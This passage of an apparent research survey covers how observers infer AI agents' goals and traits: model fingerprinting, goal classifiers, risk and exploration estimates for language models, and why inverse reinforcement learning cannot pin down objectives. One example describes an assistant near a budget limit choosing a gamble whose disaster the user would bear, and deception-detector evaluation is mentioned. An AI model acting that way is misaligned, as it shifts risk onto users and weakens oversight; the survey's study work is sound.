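Lugoloobi and colleagues tested six of their models in two harnesses. Midscene.js shows the model only screenshots of the page, while Browser Use also provides the page's text. They trained a classifier to recognise the models, and its F1 score was about 0.80 to 0.83 when they tested it on the same harness. When they tested it on the other harness, the score was between 0.10 and 0.21, with chance at about 0.17. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 0.74 and 0.81 on each.

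The task mattered too. A classifier trained on one set of Wikipedia questions and tested on another scored 41% or 50%, depending on which set it was trained on, and one trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon scored 30%. Changing the server software that runs the model had only a modest effect, and a classifier for three models still scored 0.83 to 0.84.

Oderinwale measured how much two agents differ by comparing how often each uses various sequences of actions. The measure, called Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the agents use every sequence equally often and 1 if they have no sequences in common. On this measure, the same model in two harnesses differed about as much (0.53) as different generations of a model family did (0.52 on average).

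That comparison probably overstates the usual effect of a harness, because one of the two harnesses used with Claude 3.5, Agentless, follows a fixed 13-step procedure that leaves the model little choice about what to do next. In a harness like that, the sequence of actions is very weak evidence of the agent's goal, since the harness's designers chose that sequence.

Wang and colleagues collected new reference data for each harness, so their high accuracy doesn't show that a fingerprint from one harness works in another. However, the features and settings they chose using two harnesses also worked on a third. With new reference data from that harness, they identified the model 96% of the time.

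### Habits that persist across tasks and harnesses

Some of a model's habits do persist across many harnesses, at least on average. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for them in 27,803 published trajectories from 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. They computed 318 features of what the agents did and how they wrote. To separate the effect of the model from those of the task and the harness, they fitted this equation for each feature:

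$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the feature's value in trajectory $i$ and $\mu$ is a baseline. The next three terms are the effects of the task, the harness and the model, and $e_i$ is the variation that remains. They subtracted the estimated effects of the task and the harness, then kept a feature only if it passed three checks:

- Two random halves of a model's trajectories on the same task had to give similar averages (a correlation of at least 0.7 across models and tasks).
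- Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variation.

Only 79 features passed. Zhao, Gao and colleagues then used factor analysis, which finds groups of features that rise and fall together, to reduce the 79 to six traits. Two describe actions. A "planful" model writes what it will do next at almost every step, and a "deliberate" one analyses what it has just seen before acting. The other four, "talkative", "responsible", "energetic" and "absolutist", describe how a model writes. Their names can mislead, since a "responsible" model is one that often uses words such as "we" and "please".

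These traits could confuse an observer who is trying to infer an agent's goal. An agent run by a deliberate model may seem to want safety, and one run by a model that moves quickly between tool calls may seem to be in a hurry. It is therefore better to compare an agent with others run by the same model than with agents in general. The comparison also has to be recent, because the traits change between model generations. Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date) and less "responsible" (−0.68).

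The two studies measured different things, so traits can persist across 50 harnesses even though the fingerprints of browser agents did not carry over between two. Zhao, Gao and colleagues averaged many trajectories and removed each harness's typical effect before comparing models, while the fingerprint classifier had to identify the model from one uncorrected trajectory. A feature could also pass their last check even if 90% of its remaining variation was between trajectories of the same model, so a trait may reveal little about any single episode. Zhao, Gao and colleagues also assume in their equation that a harness affects every model equally, so they can't correct for a harness that makes one model plan more and another plan less.

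### Why a failed transfer doesn't mean the goal is hidden

A classifier can fail on a new model even though the goals are still easy to tell apart. Suppose that when Llama 3.1-8B runs the agents, wealth-seeking agents take 80% of the objects they find and safety-seeking agents take 20%. A classifier learns to label an agent "wealth" if it takes more than half. Now suppose that another model picks up more of everything, so its wealth-seeking agents take 95% and its safety-seeking agents take 60%. The classifier labels them all "wealth", so its recall is 1.00 for wealth and 0 for safety, much like the pattern that Starace and Soule found. Yet a classifier trained on the new model could separate the two groups perfectly with a cutoff of 78%.

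Lugoloobi and colleagues observed a failure of this kind when identifying which model ran an agent. They told shopping agents run by four models to follow a fixed browsing procedure, which changed how the agents behaved. The F1 score of a classifier trained on the original behaviour fell from 0.92 to 0.44. After they retrained it on the new behaviour, the score was 0.96, so the new behaviour still identified the models.

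The same may be true of the goals in the dungeon game, but the transfer test can't show this because Starace and Soule did not retrain a classifier on any of the new models. They say that they measured transfer, not how well a classifier could do on each model.

A less encouraging explanation is that the new models may not have acted on the safety instruction at all. The consistency filter would not necessarily have caught this, because it mostly tests the moral profile. If agents told to seek safety chose objects the same way as agents told to seek wealth, a better classifier would not help much. Starace and Soule could check this by scoring only the new agents' choices about objects. A high score would suggest that the agents acted on their motivations and the classifier misread them.

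In either case, the classifier still labels every agent and doesn't flag unfamiliar models. An observer who doesn't know which model runs an agent could first try fingerprinting, but this is not yet reliable. When Wang and colleagues included models they had no reference data for, their method wrongly accepted these as known models in 12% to 15% of cases. It correctly identified and accepted 71% to 76% of the known ones.

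### Training on several models

The missing experiment is to train a goal classifier on agents run by several models and test it on agents run by a model left out of the training. With the four models in the transfer test, this would mean training on three and testing on the fourth, leaving out each model in turn. The classifier would then have to rely on signs of a goal that the models share, because a habit specific to one model would not help with the others.

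The result would be hard to interpret without a second classifier, trained on some of the left-out model's games and tested on others. Suppose the second classifier identifies the motivations 95% of the time. If the first does almost as well, the models express these motivations in similar ways, and an observer may be able to recognise them in an unfamiliar agent. If the first gets only 60%, the behaviour still reveals the motivations, but an observer needs labelled examples from each model to identify them reliably. If both do poorly, either the model doesn't act on its instructions or this kind of classifier can't detect them from its behaviour.

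The amount of training data should also stay the same, since a classifier trained on three models' games might do better than one trained on a single model's games just from having more examples. The left-out model should not be a close relative of any model used in training. Oderinwale compared Claude 3.7 with a smaller model trained on its trajectories, and their divergence was only 0.25, about half that of other pairs. Success on a model like that would be weak evidence that the classifier works on unrelated ones.

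Training on varied agents may not be enough to make predictions accurate for new types of agent. ToMnet was trained on many different agents and still made worse predictions about types that were not in its training data. The browser study's classifier worked on both harnesses after training on both, but Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test it on a third. Four models would also be a small sample for conclusions about language models in general. The coding study used 24 models, so a larger experiment is feasible.

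## Can risk attitude, exploration and effort be measured without labelled agents?

A goal classifier learns from agents whose goals the observer already knows, and it may need a new set of them for each underlying AI model. The observer can measure some traits without labelled agents by writing down a model of how an agent chooses, with a parameter for the trait, and finding the value that best fits the agent's own choices. Economists have long measured people's attitudes to risk this way, and researchers now apply the method to language models. The result depends on whether the assumed model of choice is right.

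### Risk attitude and noise

Suppose an agent can take a sure 50 points or gamble on an even chance of 120 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 60 points on average, so an agent that values every point equally prefers it. A risk-averse agent values each extra point less than the one before. If its utility is the square root of its points, the sure sum is worth $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$ and the gamble $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{120} \approx 5.48$, so it prefers the sure sum. Under the softmax choice rule with $\beta = 1$, it takes the sure sum with probability

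$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(7.07-5.48)}} \approx 0.83$$

The observer has to work in the other direction, from the 83% to the utility function. One percentage isn't enough for this, because different agents can produce it. Here are three that do, along with how often each would take the sure 50 over two other options:

| Agent | Even chance of 120 | Even chance of 140 | A sure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility, $\beta = 1$ | 83% | 76% | 98% |
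| Utility $x^{0.7}$, $\beta = 1.34$ | 83% | 36% | over 99% |
| Square-root utility, no noise except that it answers at random 34% of the time | 83% | 83% | 83% |

The second agent dislikes risk less than the first but acts on its preference more reliably, and these differences cancel out in the original choice. Raising the prize to 140 makes the two agents' choices differ. A question with an obvious answer identifies the third agent, because it sometimes ignores the options.

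With enough different prizes, the observer can find the one at which the agent is indifferent. That prize depends only on the utility function. It is 200 for square-root utility, about 135 for $x^{0.7}$ and 100 for an agent that values every point equally. $\beta$ determines how sharply the agent's choices change as the prize passes the indifference value. In practice, researchers fit the utility function and $\beta$ together, usually by choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable.

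### Checking for a stable preference

An agent may have no stable preference to measure. Its choices might depend on the order of the options, for example. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested 12 models for such problems before estimating their risk aversion. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios and answer with a single letter. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies. They used six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

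| Test | What a consistent agent does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.76–1.00 |
| Reflexivity | Chooses A and B equally often when they are the same portfolio | 0.00–0.84 |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a higher return with less risk | 1.00 |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.86–1.00 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually overtakes another | 1.00 |
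| Independence | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.12–0.92 |

The models therefore ranked portfolios sensibly, but how strongly they preferred one portfolio to another depended on things that should not matter. In a single comparison, an independence score of 0.12 means that adding the worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two about 15-fold.

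The order of the options mattered most in close decisions. Buchanan and Foster showed seven of the models each pair in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk. It happened in 14% of pairs that required a trade-off and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally attractive. The 14% figure contradicts their argument that the bias has no economic consequences because it appears only between identical portfolios. Close decisions also reveal the most about an agent's risk attitude. For the risk estimates, they corrected the bias by combining each model's answers to the two orders.

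### Estimates of risk aversion

When a language model answers with one letter, the softmax rule describes exactly how it picks the letter, because the model uses that rule to turn its raw scores for the letters into probabilities. What Buchanan and Foster had to assume was the form of the utility function:

$$V = \mu - r(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected return and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, both in per cent. The model's risk aversion is $r$, which is zero for an agent that cares only about the expected return. (They call it $\beta$, but here $\beta$ already means reliability.) They read the raw scores of seven models with public weights, and estimated the probabilities for five closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, from repeated answers.

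All 12 estimates of $r$ were positive, ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For example, an agent with $r = 0.0049$ would be indifferent between a cautious portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one with a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. The estimates therefore imply that Qwen prefers the bold portfolio and Ministral the cautious one. The difference in utility between the two portfolios is more than three times as large for Ministral as for Qwen. But both models would choose their preferred portfolio about two thirds of the time, because Ministral follows its preference less reliably ($\beta$ is 0.10 for Ministral and 0.31 for Qwen).

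For some models, the estimate depends heavily on the wording of the question. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences with a compact list, Ministral's estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Llama 3.1-8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which makes it almost indifferent to risk. But Gemma 4's stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings they tried. Letting four models reason before they answered lowered the estimate for two and raised it for the other two. An observer should repeat the measurement with several prompts before treating the result as a trait of the model.

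Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on models with a known $r$. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B towards two preset values, adjusting the model until the gap between its scores for A and B matched the gap that the target implied. On new pairs of portfolios, the method returned 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their standard errors (0.000003 and 0.000017) both lie well outside. The errors are small enough not to matter for most purposes. The test shows that the method can recover a preference of the assumed form from a model trained to have one, but not that the choices of models without that training take that form.

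In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had six small models choose between lotteries. They fitted a wide range of standard utility functions to each model's choices and used the best one to predict choices they had held back. The predictions were right 94% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 83% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the versions of these models without instruction training, accuracy was 70% and 75% respectively. It was lowest, at 60%, for a version of Llama trained to reason before answering, while guessing between two options would be right about half the time. They warn that little can be learned about a model from a utility function that predicts its choices badly. A standard questionnaire had missed these differences, rating all six models' risk tolerance as "average".

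Low accuracy can mean that the agent follows a rule outside the fitted family, or that it chooses so noisily that even the right function would predict badly. For example, no function can predict the first agent in the table of gambles more than 83% of the time when it chooses between 50 points and a chance of 120. Asking the agent the same question many times would show how much of the error is noise.

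### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

A model with a single reliability parameter doesn't distinguish between kinds of mistake. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits several kinds of mistake at the same time as the preferences. It studies social preferences, not risk, but the same approach could be used for risk.

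Their agents played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one of them, each player receives 10 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common fund. A contribution costs the player more than it gets back but increases the players' total earnings. An agent that contributes little may not care about its partner, may not look beyond the current round, or may give later rounds little weight. The probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ is

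$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\epsilon}{n} + (1-\epsilon)\left(\omega\,p_{\text{short}} + (1-\omega)\,p_{\text{long}}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{long}}$ is the softmax probability of the action for an agent that plans to the end of the game, possibly discounting later rounds. $p_{\text{short}}$ is the same probability for an agent that considers only the current round, and $\omega$ is how often the agent plans in this short-sighted way. The agent picks one of the $n$ actions at random with probability $\epsilon$. Both softmax terms also allow for a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous action.

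Abels and colleagues created known targets by giving three models written personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. The joint model predicted new choices better than a model that fitted preferences but assumed near-perfect planning, and better than one that fixed the preferences at their targets and fitted only the mistakes. The estimated preferences correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but some estimates were far off. For example, the environmental persona should have had a weight of 1 on the environment, but the average estimate was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

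A model fitted in one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the agent acts optimally on its persona. Preferences measured with standard one-off choice tests carried over less well. Agents without a persona valued their partner's earnings about as much as their own in those tests, but gave their partner's earnings almost no weight in the games. Limited planning can't fully explain the gap, because it persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. A risk attitude measured with lottery questions may likewise fail to predict what the agent does in the middle of a task.

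Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting everything at once doesn't guarantee a unique split between preferences and mistakes. Their starting assumptions favour good planning and few random choices, so the fit will tend to attribute unusual behaviour to preferences when the data are consistent with either explanation.

### Exploration

An agent explores when it passes over the option that looks best so far. In directed exploration it picks an option because it knows little about it. In random exploration its choices simply vary, whatever it knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured both kinds with bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between options ("arms", after the arms of slot machines) whose average payouts it has to learn. In their model, the probability of choosing arm $k$ is

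$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\beta(Q_k + \phi S_k + \rho I_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta(Q_j + \phi S_j + \rho I_j)}}$$

$Q_k$ is the agent's estimate of the arm's average payout and $S_k$ is its uncertainty about that estimate. $I_k$ is 1 if the agent chose the same arm last time and 0 otherwise. A high $\phi$ means more directed exploration, a low $\beta$ means more random exploration, and a high $\rho$ means more repetition.

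The observer can't see the agent's estimates, so the method computes what a good statistical learner would believe after the same payouts. In the simpler of the two tasks, the arms' average payouts have a variance of 100, and each arm's payouts have a variance of 10 around its average. After one payout, a learner that knows these settings moves its estimate 100/(100 + 10), or 91%, of the way towards that payout. The standard deviation of its belief about the arm's average falls from 10 to about 3.

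Suppose an agent estimates a familiar arm at 50, with an uncertainty of 2, and a neglected arm at 48, with an uncertainty of 6. Let $\beta = 0.2$ and ignore repetition. Without directed exploration ($\phi = 0$), the agent tries the neglected arm 40% of the time. With $\phi = 1$, the arms are worth 52 and 54 to it, and the figure rises to 60%. A lower $\beta$ alone would move the 40% towards 50% but never past it. A fondness for risk could also push the figure past 50%, but an agent that explores in order to learn should stop in the last round, when it has no later choices in which to use the information.

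Zhang and colleagues checked the method on simulated agents with known settings and recovered the average value of $\phi$ to within about 1%. They also applied it to standard bandit algorithms. The fitted $\phi$ was large, as it should be, for an algorithm that adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty. For another that picks an arm at random a fixed share of the time, the fitted $\beta$ fell as that share rose.

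They then compared language models with data from people who had done the same tasks. The simpler task had two arms and ten rounds. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 explored more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration when they answered immediately. Asking them to think out loud first made their exploration more directed and less random. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason, showed more directed exploration than people when set to think hard. Counting how often each agent chose the best-looking arm would have missed most of these differences, because people did so 89% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 90%.

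The harder task had four arms whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, so an agent had to retry neglected arms occasionally to see whether they had improved. On this task, even the models that reasoned did much less directed exploration than people. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, $\phi$ was negative whether or not they reasoned out loud, meaning they avoided the arms they knew least about. People's total payouts fell least short of what always choosing the best arm would have earned, although reasoning brought some models close. All of these models are now several generations old, and each played the harder task only 15 times per setting, so the results are better evidence that the method works than of how current agents behave.

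### Effort and limited planning

An agent that takes the nearest exit may dislike long walks, or it may not have planned far enough ahead to find a better exit. Suppose one exit is 4 moves away and worth 10 points, and another is 8 moves away and worth 16. An agent that subtracts 2 points for each move values them at 2 and 0, so it takes the near one. An agent that subtracts only 1 point for each move would value them at 6 and 8, but if it plans just five moves ahead, it doesn't find the far exit and also takes the near one.

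Making the far exit worth 30 points would change the hurried agent's choice but not the short-sighted one's. A sign showing the way to the far exit would instead change the short-sighted agent's choice, because it makes the route easier to find without making it shorter.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turned this idea into a statistical model. They illustrate it with an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even though it is no longer. A cost per move can't explain the switch. Nor can the softmax rule with true values, since the true value of each route hasn't changed. Their model gives the agent a planning budget $b$, such as the number of moves it looks ahead, and averages over the possible budgets:

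$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p(b)\,\pi(a \mid s; R, b)$$

$R$ is the reward function and $\pi$ the choice rule of an agent with that budget. The observer estimates the rewards and the distribution of budgets together. This is computationally feasible because a search 20 moves deep passes through all the smaller depths, so one search gives the predictions for every budget.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly, whereas fitting a softmax model to the same data revealed no significant differences between the agents. The budget model also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for the softmax model. The softmax model is a weak comparison here, since guessing among four directions would be right about 25% of the time. The conditions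 were also ideal for the budget model, because the agents planned exactly as it assumes. In later experiments with people playing chess and describing colours to one another, the inferred budgets correlated with the players' skill and task difficulty.

The language model agents that Arghal and colleagues tested strayed more in larger mazes. A planning budget could explain this without assuming that the agents had become curious. But the observer would have to assume a particular search procedure, and a language model may not plan by looking ahead one move at a time.

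### The threat of early termination

An agent's apparent attitude to risk can also depend on what ends the episode. Suppose an agent values every point equally and chooses twice between a sure 50 points and an even chance of 120 or nothing. If it wins nothing, the episode ends. In the second round it gambles, because the gamble is worth 60 points on average. In the first round, taking the sure 50 guarantees that it reaches the second gamble, for an expected total of 110. Gambling first gives it an even chance of 120 plus the later 60, or 90 on average. It therefore takes the sure points first and gambles second, though its utility function stays the same. An observer who fitted a utility function to the first choice alone would wrongly call the agent risk-averse.

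Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analysed agents that have a budget and must stop when it runs out. The value of having budget $b$ at time $t$ is

$$v_t(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(-b, R)\right] + \sum_{b'>0} P(b' \mid b)\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

The first term is the average immediate reward, which encourages risk because the agent can't lose more than it has left. The second term is the value of carrying on, which encourages caution because the agent gets it only if some budget $b'$ remains.

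In one example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied and has one answer left to give. The user leaves if total satisfaction falls to zero.

| Answer | Effect on satisfaction | Average effect | Average effect the agent counts, if satisfaction is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

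Without the risk of the user leaving, the moderate answer is best. At a satisfaction of 10, any loss beyond 10 makes no difference to the assistant, so it chooses the very detailed answer despite a 5% chance of a disaster that the user would still have to bear. If satisfaction were above 50, it would choose the moderate answer again, even though its reward function is the same in every case.

To measure a deployed agent's risk attitude, an observer therefore needs to know its spending caps, step limits and anything else that might make it stop. Offering the agent the same choices with a larger budget would show whether its caution or boldness comes from the limit. But the theory describes agents that plan optimally around their limits. A language model agent that loses track of its budget might not react to the larger one, even if an optimal agent would.

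## Why do many objectives fit the same behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In its basic form, the observer knows what every action does and what the agent would do in every state, and assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that even with this much information, many reward functions still fit. These always include the function that is zero everywhere, because if nothing earns any reward, all policies are equally good and the observed policy is optimal.

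### Four rewards for one policy

Suppose an agent lives in two rooms, a hall and a vault, and at each step can stay where it is or move to the other room. Its discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, which means that a reward counts half as much for each step the agent has to wait for it. The agent always goes to the vault and stays there. This policy is optimal under all four of these reward functions:

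| Step | Original | Rescaled | Shaped | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to vault | 1 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Stay in the vault | 1 | 8 | −1 | 0 |
| Vault to hall | 0 | 3 | −4 | 0 |

The original reward function gives 1 point for each step that ends in the vault. The rescaled function multiplies this by 5 and adds 3, which changes only the units, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

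The shaped reward function adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for going from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a number. Here $\Phi$ is 4 for the vault and 0 for the hall. Entering the vault earns 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 3, and staying there earns 1 + 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −1. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state. The agent can't change where it starts, so shaping doesn't change the ranking of its policies. *4 Inverse RL*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the general proof.

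Taken literally, the shaped reward describes an agent that enjoys entering the vault, dislikes every moment it spends there, and stays only because leaving would be worse. In these two rooms, this agent behaves the same way as one that simply likes the vault.

Ng and Russell also worked out exactly which reward functions fit a policy when rewards depend only on the state. The condition is that, for every action $a$,

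$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

$R$ lists the reward for each state. $P_a$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action $a$, $P_\pi$ holds the corresponding probabilities under the policy, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition therefore requires the policy's action to lead to at least as much expected discounted reward as any other action. For the two rooms, this means that the vault's reward must be at least as high as the hall's. We can infer from the policy how the agent ranks the rooms, but not how much better it finds the vault.

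Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this rule assigns 1 to the vault and 0 to the hall. It excludes the zero reward function, but the agent's behaviour is no more evidence for 1 and 0 than for, say, 1 and 0.9.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh argue in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that two rescaled versions of a reward function are the same objective in different units, because they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Other reward functions lead to the same behaviour only in the environment the observer has seen. In one of their examples, an agent in a grid world takes a shortest path to square $x$ from wherever it starts. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward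 at square $y$ and pass through $y$ whenever a shortest path allows. These two objectives could lead to different behaviour if someone moved the walls so that $x$ was 11 steps away and $y$ only 4.

### The same policy from opposite rewards

All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally, and the ambiguity gets much worse without that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function $R$ combined with a planner $p$. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes any biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and has to infer both $R$ and $p$.

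At least three kinds of agent would settle in the vault:

- A rational agent that gets a reward for being in the vault.
- An anti-rational agent that gets a penalty for being in the vault and always chooses the worst option.
- An indifferent agent that follows a fixed rule, "go to the vault", whatever its reward function is.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't show whether it is rational or anti-rational. If someone moved the vault to the far end of a maze, the rational agent would seek it out as the best place and the anti-rational agent would seek it out as the worst. In general, for any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $-p$ combined with $-R$ always produces the same policy as $p$ combined with $R$.

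Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, is not enough to identify an agent's objectives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Adding one step to that program, applying the planner to the reward function, produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The description of the indifferent agent consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero. This makes it hardly more complex than the policy, and so among the simplest explanations of any behaviour. The anti-rational agent is almost exactly as simple as the rational one, because its description needs only two extra minus signs.

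Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones, because for a human it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. An artificial agent might be an exception. If a program searches for the move with the highest score, the search and the score may be the shortest description of what it does. Even then, the reasonable explanation would only tie with the odd ones. The argument also depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as negation, in a few symbols.

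People still attribute goals to one another constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, which they call normative, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observers can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone. Abels and colleagues used assumptions of this kind to separate preferences from mistakes, starting with ones that favoured good planning and few random choices.

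Calling the agent rational with reward $R$ predicts the same actions as calling it anti-rational with reward $-R$. If an objective is what an agent's choices tend to bring about, being in the vault is the agent's objective under both descriptions. The difference matters if someone uses the inferred reward function for another purpose, such as training a more capable agent, because a good planner given $R$ would do the opposite of one given $-R$. Armstrong and Mindermann note that, without any assumption about the planner, nobody who acts on an inferred reward function can rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

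### Wrong assumptions about how the agent chooses

In practice, the observer has to assume something about how the agent chooses, and some wrong assumptions do more damage than others. Under the softmax choice rule, doubling every reward and halving the reliability parameter $\beta$ leaves the policy unchanged. An observer who assumes twice the true $\beta$ will therefore infer the right reward function at half its size, which is harmless. (This applies only if the observer estimates the rewards freely, not if the candidate goals have fixed values.)

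An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor can misjudge what an agent values. Suppose an agent can take a silver cup now or a golden idol two steps later, but not both. It values the cup at 1 and the idol at 3, and its discount factor is 0.5 per step. The idol is worth only 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 to it now, so it takes the cup. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the agent values the cup at least 0.9², or 81%, as much as the idol, when it values the cup only a third as much. If the agent made the same choice a thousand times, the observer would only become more confident in the wrong answer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that an observer who treats people's repeated mistakes as random noise will make similar errors.

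An agent's false beliefs can also mislead the observer, and it is hard to find out what a language model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) reports that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes. A model that contradicts something it said under another prompt may therefore be honest both times.

### An agent with a known objective and unknown beliefs

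Bellot and colleagues worked out how much uncertainty remains when the objective is known and only the agent's beliefs are in doubt. They make three main assumptions. First, the agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the action with the best expected outcome according to this model. Second, the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about the effects of its actions in the training environment. Third, the observer can see the outcome the agent is trying to improve, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

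The observer then wants to predict what the agent will do after a known change to its environment. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the observer can provably rule out at least one of its possible actions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

Their example is the medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B and then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. These are the results for each treatment in the training environment, as shares of all patients:

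| Treatment | Fixed level, good outcome | Fixed level, bad outcome | Other level, good outcome | Other level, bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The first two columns cover the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already at the level that the new drug produces. The drug changes nothing for these patients, so 20% of all patients are certain to do well on treatment A, and 40% on treatment B. The data don't show what would happen to the remaining 60% at the new level. All of them might do well, or none might, so the AI could expect a success rate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment A, and from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment B.

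The preference gap is the difference between the outcomes that the AI expects from two treatments. Its lowest possible value for B over A combines the worst case for B with the best case for A:

$$\min \Delta_{B>A} = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4$$

For A over B, it is

$$\min \Delta_{A>B} = 0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$$

If the first figure were positive, the AI would prefer B under every world model that fits the data, so the observer could rule out A. Similarly, a positive second figure would rule out B. Both figures are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment, and the AI is not even weakly predictable.

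Their theorem extends this calculation to any number of actions and to cases where the agent sees other information before choosing. It also shows that the bounds can't be improved without further assumptions. If the bounds don't rule out an action, there are always two world models that fit the data, one where the action is better than the alternative and one where it isn't.

The result would be different if the AI had seen the new situation more often in training. Suppose 90% of the training patients already had the new blood pressure level, and that at this level A helped half of them and B helped all of them. Across all training patients, the success rate would then be between 0.45 and 0.55 for A and at least 0.9 for B, so the observer could rule out A. If A helps half of the patients at that level and B helps all of them, the observer can rule out A whenever more than two thirds of the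 training patients were at that level.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They fall to −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI instead maximises its own idea of health, which agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where that outcome is good. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's objective relates to the measured outcome, both bounds are −1 and the observer learns nothing from the data. The same is true if the AI knows that its environment has changed but not how.

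The theorem also matters for inferring objectives. Suppose the AI gives the new patients treatment A. An observer who assumes the AI expects B to work better would conclude that it prefers bad outcomes. But the training data fit both expectations equally well, so the AI might expect A to work better and be trying to help.

Bellot and colleagues show that fairness is even harder to infer. Under one common definition, a decision is fair to a person if the outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so an observer can never prove that it means to be unfair.

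### Narrowing the possibilities

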